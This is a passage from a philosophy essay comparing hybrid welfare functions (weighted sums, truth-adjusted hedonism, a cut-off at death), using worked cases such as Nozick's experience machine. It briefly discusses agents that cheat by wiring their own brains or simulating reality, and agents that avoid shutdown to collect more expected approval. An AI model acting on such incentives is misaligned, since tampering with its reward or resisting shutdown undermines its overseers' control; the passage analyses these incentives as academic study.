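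Xu and Hubinger note that an agent that values only its internal states has a reason to cheat by putting wires in its brain, while one that values only its observations has a reason to do so by building itself a virtual reality. An agent that also cares about the environment is still tempted to cheat in these ways, but it may lose something it values if it does.

### Adding experience and the world

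The simplest hybrid goal is a weighted sum, U = x + w × r, where x measures the person's experience, r measures how closely the world matches what the person wants, and w is the weight the person gives to the world.

Suppose Clara, a novelist, considers Nozick's machine. Her ordinary life would contain 60 units of pleasure, and her real books and friendships would be worth 40 on the world term. The machine offers 90 units of pleasure and nothing on the world term. If w is the weight she gives the world term, she will enter if 90 > 60 + 40w, or w < 0.75.

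At w = 0.5, Clara enters the machine, by 90 to 80. She still gives up 20 units of something she cares about, so her reluctance makes sense. A hedonist, with w = 0, would give up only the smaller pleasure. At w = 1, Clara refuses, by 100 to 90, but she would enter if the machine offered more than 100 units of pleasure, or if its owners promised to build a hospital worth more than 10 on her world term. To describe someone who would refuse the machine however much pleasure it offered, the theorist has to put a ceiling on x or give the world term absolute priority.

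The sum includes facts about the world directly, so it also includes events after death. If Zed gives his comfort a weight of 1 and his cremation a weight of w, the contract scores higher than the pill when 6w > 1, which means when w is above about 0.17. The comfort is the same either way, so it drops out of the comparison.

Using one weight for both cases makes the theory easier to test. If Zed faced Clara's choice about the machine, he would take the pill and enter the machine if his weight were below 0.17, sign the contract and enter if it were between 0.17 and 0.75, and sign and refuse if it were higher. No single weight would lead him to take the pill and refuse the machine. If he did so, the theorist would have to give his friendships and his remains separate weights. That may be accurate, since people can care about one and not the other, but separate weights could fit any pair of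 choices.

An agent that values the sum still has a motive for self-deception when it cannot act on the truth. Suppose Zed has signed, the firm closes while he is ill, and his chance of cremation falls back to 30%. The news would destroy his comfort, which is worth 4. If he is well enough to hire another firm for 2, hearing the news is worth 9 + 4 − 2 = 11 and ignorance is worth 3 + 4 = 7, so he should want his nurse to tell him. If he is too ill to do anything, hearing the news is worth 3 and ignorance is still worth 7, so he should want her not to tell him.

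The problem of specifying the world term also remains, and the theorist has to choose w as well.

### Multiplying pleasure by truth

A second way to combine the inputs is to let facts about the world change how much a pleasure is worth. The best-known example is Fred Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism, which treats pleasure as an attitude. Heathwood (2006) explains in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* that, on this view of pleasure, a person takes pleasure in something being the case, such as having won an election. A sensation is pleasant if the person takes pleasure in feeling it. A person can therefore take pleasure in something that is false.

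Berkovski (2012), in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, writes the adjustment as a rule for a pleasure of intensity I:

- If what the person enjoys is really so, the pleasure adds I to their welfare.
- If it is not, the pleasure adds n × I, where n is well below 1 but above 0.

Suppose n is one fifth and Clara takes 10 units of pleasure in the belief that her last book will survive. If a fire destroys every copy after her death, her pleasure was about something false and adds only 2 units to her welfare. The fire therefore reduces her welfare by 8, although she never felt the loss. Heathwood notes that the theory allows "posthumous harm of a certain sort", even though it counts only pleasures as good in themselves.

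The size of the harm depends on how much Clara enjoyed her belief, not on how much she wanted the book to survive. A gloomier author might want her book to survive more than anything else, but expect it to vanish and take no pleasure in the thought. The fire would then count as no harm to her. Suppose each author could leave copies with a library, raising her book's chance of survival from 30% to 90%. This would be worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 to Clara but nothing to the gloomier author unless it cheered her up, which misdescribes what the two women are trying to bring about.

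The rule does better with Scarre's pair of cases. King Priam died happily deluded about Troy, and the painter Vin Gough died in despair, with critics praising him only afterward. Priam's pleasure loses most of its value when Troy falls. If the theorist also discounts pain based on false beliefs, and Vin Gough suffered partly because he thought nobody would ever admire his pictures, the later praise makes that part of his suffering count for less. The same value of n gives both verdicts, so the theorist doesn't have to change the emphasis between the two stories.

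In Nozick's machine, most of Clara's 90 units of pleasure would be about books she had not written and friends who did not exist. If all of it were about such things, and all the pleasure in her ordinary life were about real things, she would enter only if 90n > 60, which means n must be above two thirds. With n at one fifth, the machine is worth 18 to her, and it would have to offer more than 300 units of pleasure before she would enter.

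But the discount wouldn't apply to every machine. Berkovski imagines a diner who loves cheesecake, can't stand chicken, and enjoys a dessert that tastes like cheesecake but is really chicken. The diner's pleasure is about something false if it is pleasure in eating cheesecake, but not if it is pleasure in the taste alone, because the taste is real. A machine that supplied only tastes, warmth and music could therefore give Clara 90 units at full value, and under the rule she should enter. Someone who would refuse this machine too must want something more than pleasures that are about real things.

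Zed's case shows that the value of a pleasure can depend on what the pleasure is about. If his comfort comes from the thought that somebody will cremate him, the contract is worth 4 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) − 2 = 1.68 and the pill 4 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) − 1 = 0.76, so he should sign. If it comes from the thought that he has a contract, signing makes that thought true, and it stays true even if he is later buried. The theorist has to decide which thought comforts Zed, although Zed may never have distinguished the two.

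The product therefore changes the specification problem without solving it. The designer does not need to list good things, because the person's own pleasures determine what matters. However, the function must still identify the object of each pleasure and check whether it is real. This is the pointers problem again, and Agnes's comfort about her soul would raise the same questions about wording as before.

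The agent still has a motive to deceive itself, though a weaker one than in the sum, because ten units of false confidence are worth 2, which is better than no pleasure. Setting n to zero would remove the gain from beliefs that are certainly false, but a comforting belief with a 30% chance of being true would still be worth 3. An agent could also learn to enjoy only things that are certain to be true, such as facts of arithmetic, and then stop caring what happens to its books.

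The formal framework also needs to change. Xu and Hubinger score each step separately and add the scores. Clara's pleasure and the fire occur at different steps, so this method fails here for the same reason it failed with Zed's forgotten request.

### Whether the product is still hedonism

Berkovski considers the objection that later facts can't reduce an earlier pleasure. The diner may feel disgusted on learning about the chicken, but "Pleasure has a date", and the dessert was just as enjoyable at the time. A defender can answer that later facts, such as the fire in Clara's case, change how much a pleasure contributes to welfare but not how intense it was.

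Berkovski's main objection comes from G. E. Moore. If two equally intense pleasures can differ in value because one is about something true, then truth is a source of value in addition to pleasure. Feldman replies by treating the object as part of the pleasure itself. Berkovski compares this to using the word "desk" for a desk together with the phone on it. We could speak that way, but we would learn nothing new about desks, and we would still need a reason for valuing the extra part. A reviewer of Feldman's book *Pleasure and the Good Life* also thinks that such adjustments abandon hedonism's guiding idea.

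Moore's objection seems right about the name, but it is not a reason to reject the function. Nozick concluded from the experience machine that "something matters to us in addition to experience", and multiplying pleasure by truth is one way to formalize that.

The function also might not measure welfare. Heathwood thinks a deluded life can be just as good for the person living it, and that we rank it lower because it has less dignity or achievement. He offers the truth adjustment to readers who disagree. If Heathwood is right, Clara could still refuse the machine because she wants to achieve something, so the hybrid might describe her goals without measuring her welfare.

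Heathwood suggests that the multiplier could be how worthy each thing is of being enjoyed, rather than truth. Berkovski finds a similar rule in Aristotle, with a negative multiplier for bad activities such as torture. Derek Parfit proposed that hedonists and their opponents had each seen "only half the truth", because what is good for someone is to be engaged in worthwhile activities and to want to be engaged in them. On his view, great knowledge without any pleasure is worth nothing to the person who has it, whereas a weighted sum would still give it some value.

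### Stopping the count at death

A third hybrid is a weighted sum whose world term includes only facts up to the person's death. If all the value of Clara's books and friendships falls within her lifetime, she refuses the machine as before. A secret affair can still harm the deceived businessman, but the fire does not harm Clara and the burial does not harm Zed.

The table compares the three hybrids, with w = 1 for both sums and n = 0.2 for the product. It assumes that Zed's comfort is about being cremated.

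| Option | Sum | Product | Sum that stops at death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara's ordinary life | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Clara's life in the machine | 90 | 18 | 90 |
| Zed signs the contract | 11 | 1.68 | 2 |
| Zed does nothing | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Zed takes the pill | 6 | 0.76 | 3 |

Clara stays out of the machine under all three functions, but Zed takes the pill under the third. The third function is therefore a poor description of what he wants, even if it is a useful measure of his welfare.

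A measure of welfare that uses the cut-off needs a reason for it. Mark Overvold used a similar restriction, and according to Heathwood, some desire theorists restrict their theories because they find posthumous harm counterintuitive. If that is the only reason, the cut-off assumes that posthumous harm is impossible, so it cannot support that conclusion.

The Existence Requirement is a better reason, because people can accept it without having thought about burials. But it does not imply the cut-off by itself, because the Time-of-Desire View satisfies it and still counts the burial as a harm. The theorist has to add a claim about timing. One option is the Time-of-Object View. Another, which Heathwood attributes to Eden Lin, is that people benefit at the time of the desire or of its object, whichever is later. Either claim, combined with the Existence Requirement, rules out posthumous harm.

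These two claims give different results in a case that the cut-off was not designed to fit. Suppose a woman hopes, correctly, that her great-grandmother had a happy childhood. On the first claim, the benefit would have to come before the woman was born, so the Requirement excludes it, whereas on Lin's it comes when she forms the hope, so it can count. A theorist who gives a real reason for the cut-off therefore takes on a further commitment that others can test. One who excludes everything after death but has no account of events before birth has probably just chosen the cut-off to fit the judgment about Zed.

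The cut-off at death has odd effects near the end of a life, even with a reason behind it. If the last copy of Clara's book burns without her knowing an hour before she dies, she may lose a great deal, but she loses nothing if it burns an hour after. A publisher who had to pulp the book could therefore prevent the loss to her by waiting until she died.

The cut-off makes the world term easier to specify because the model can end when the agent does, as Hibbard's already does. The agent has as much incentive to deceive itself as it does under the ordinary sum, and a stronger incentive to do so about its funeral. The funeral counts for nothing under the cut-off, so knowing the truth about it can't make up for any discomfort that truth causes.

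### Dying for somebody else

The experience and world terms of a hybrid agent's goal can also conflict when the agent could save something by dying. Xu and Hubinger point out that an agent that adds up the approval it expects in the future will avoid shutdown to collect more. The experience term gives a hybrid agent the same motive to stay alive, but the world term may outweigh it.

The mother in the earlier example can push her child off a railway track but will die before seeing whether the child is clear. If staying back would give her 30 more units of pleasure, even after her grief, and the child's life is worth 100 on her world term, then under the ordinary sum she pushes when 100w > 30, or w > 0.3. She does it for the child's sake and doesn't need to see the result.

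The product can also make her push, but for a strange reason. Suppose she has already taken 50 units of pleasure in the thought that her child will grow up. If the child dies, only 10 of those units still count, and the 30 she has yet to experience bring her total to 40. If she pushes and the child grows up, she keeps all 50. She would be giving her life to protect the value of her own past happiness. A mother who had spent those years worrying instead would have no such reason to push.

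If the world term stops at her death, the child's later life counts for nothing, so she stays back.
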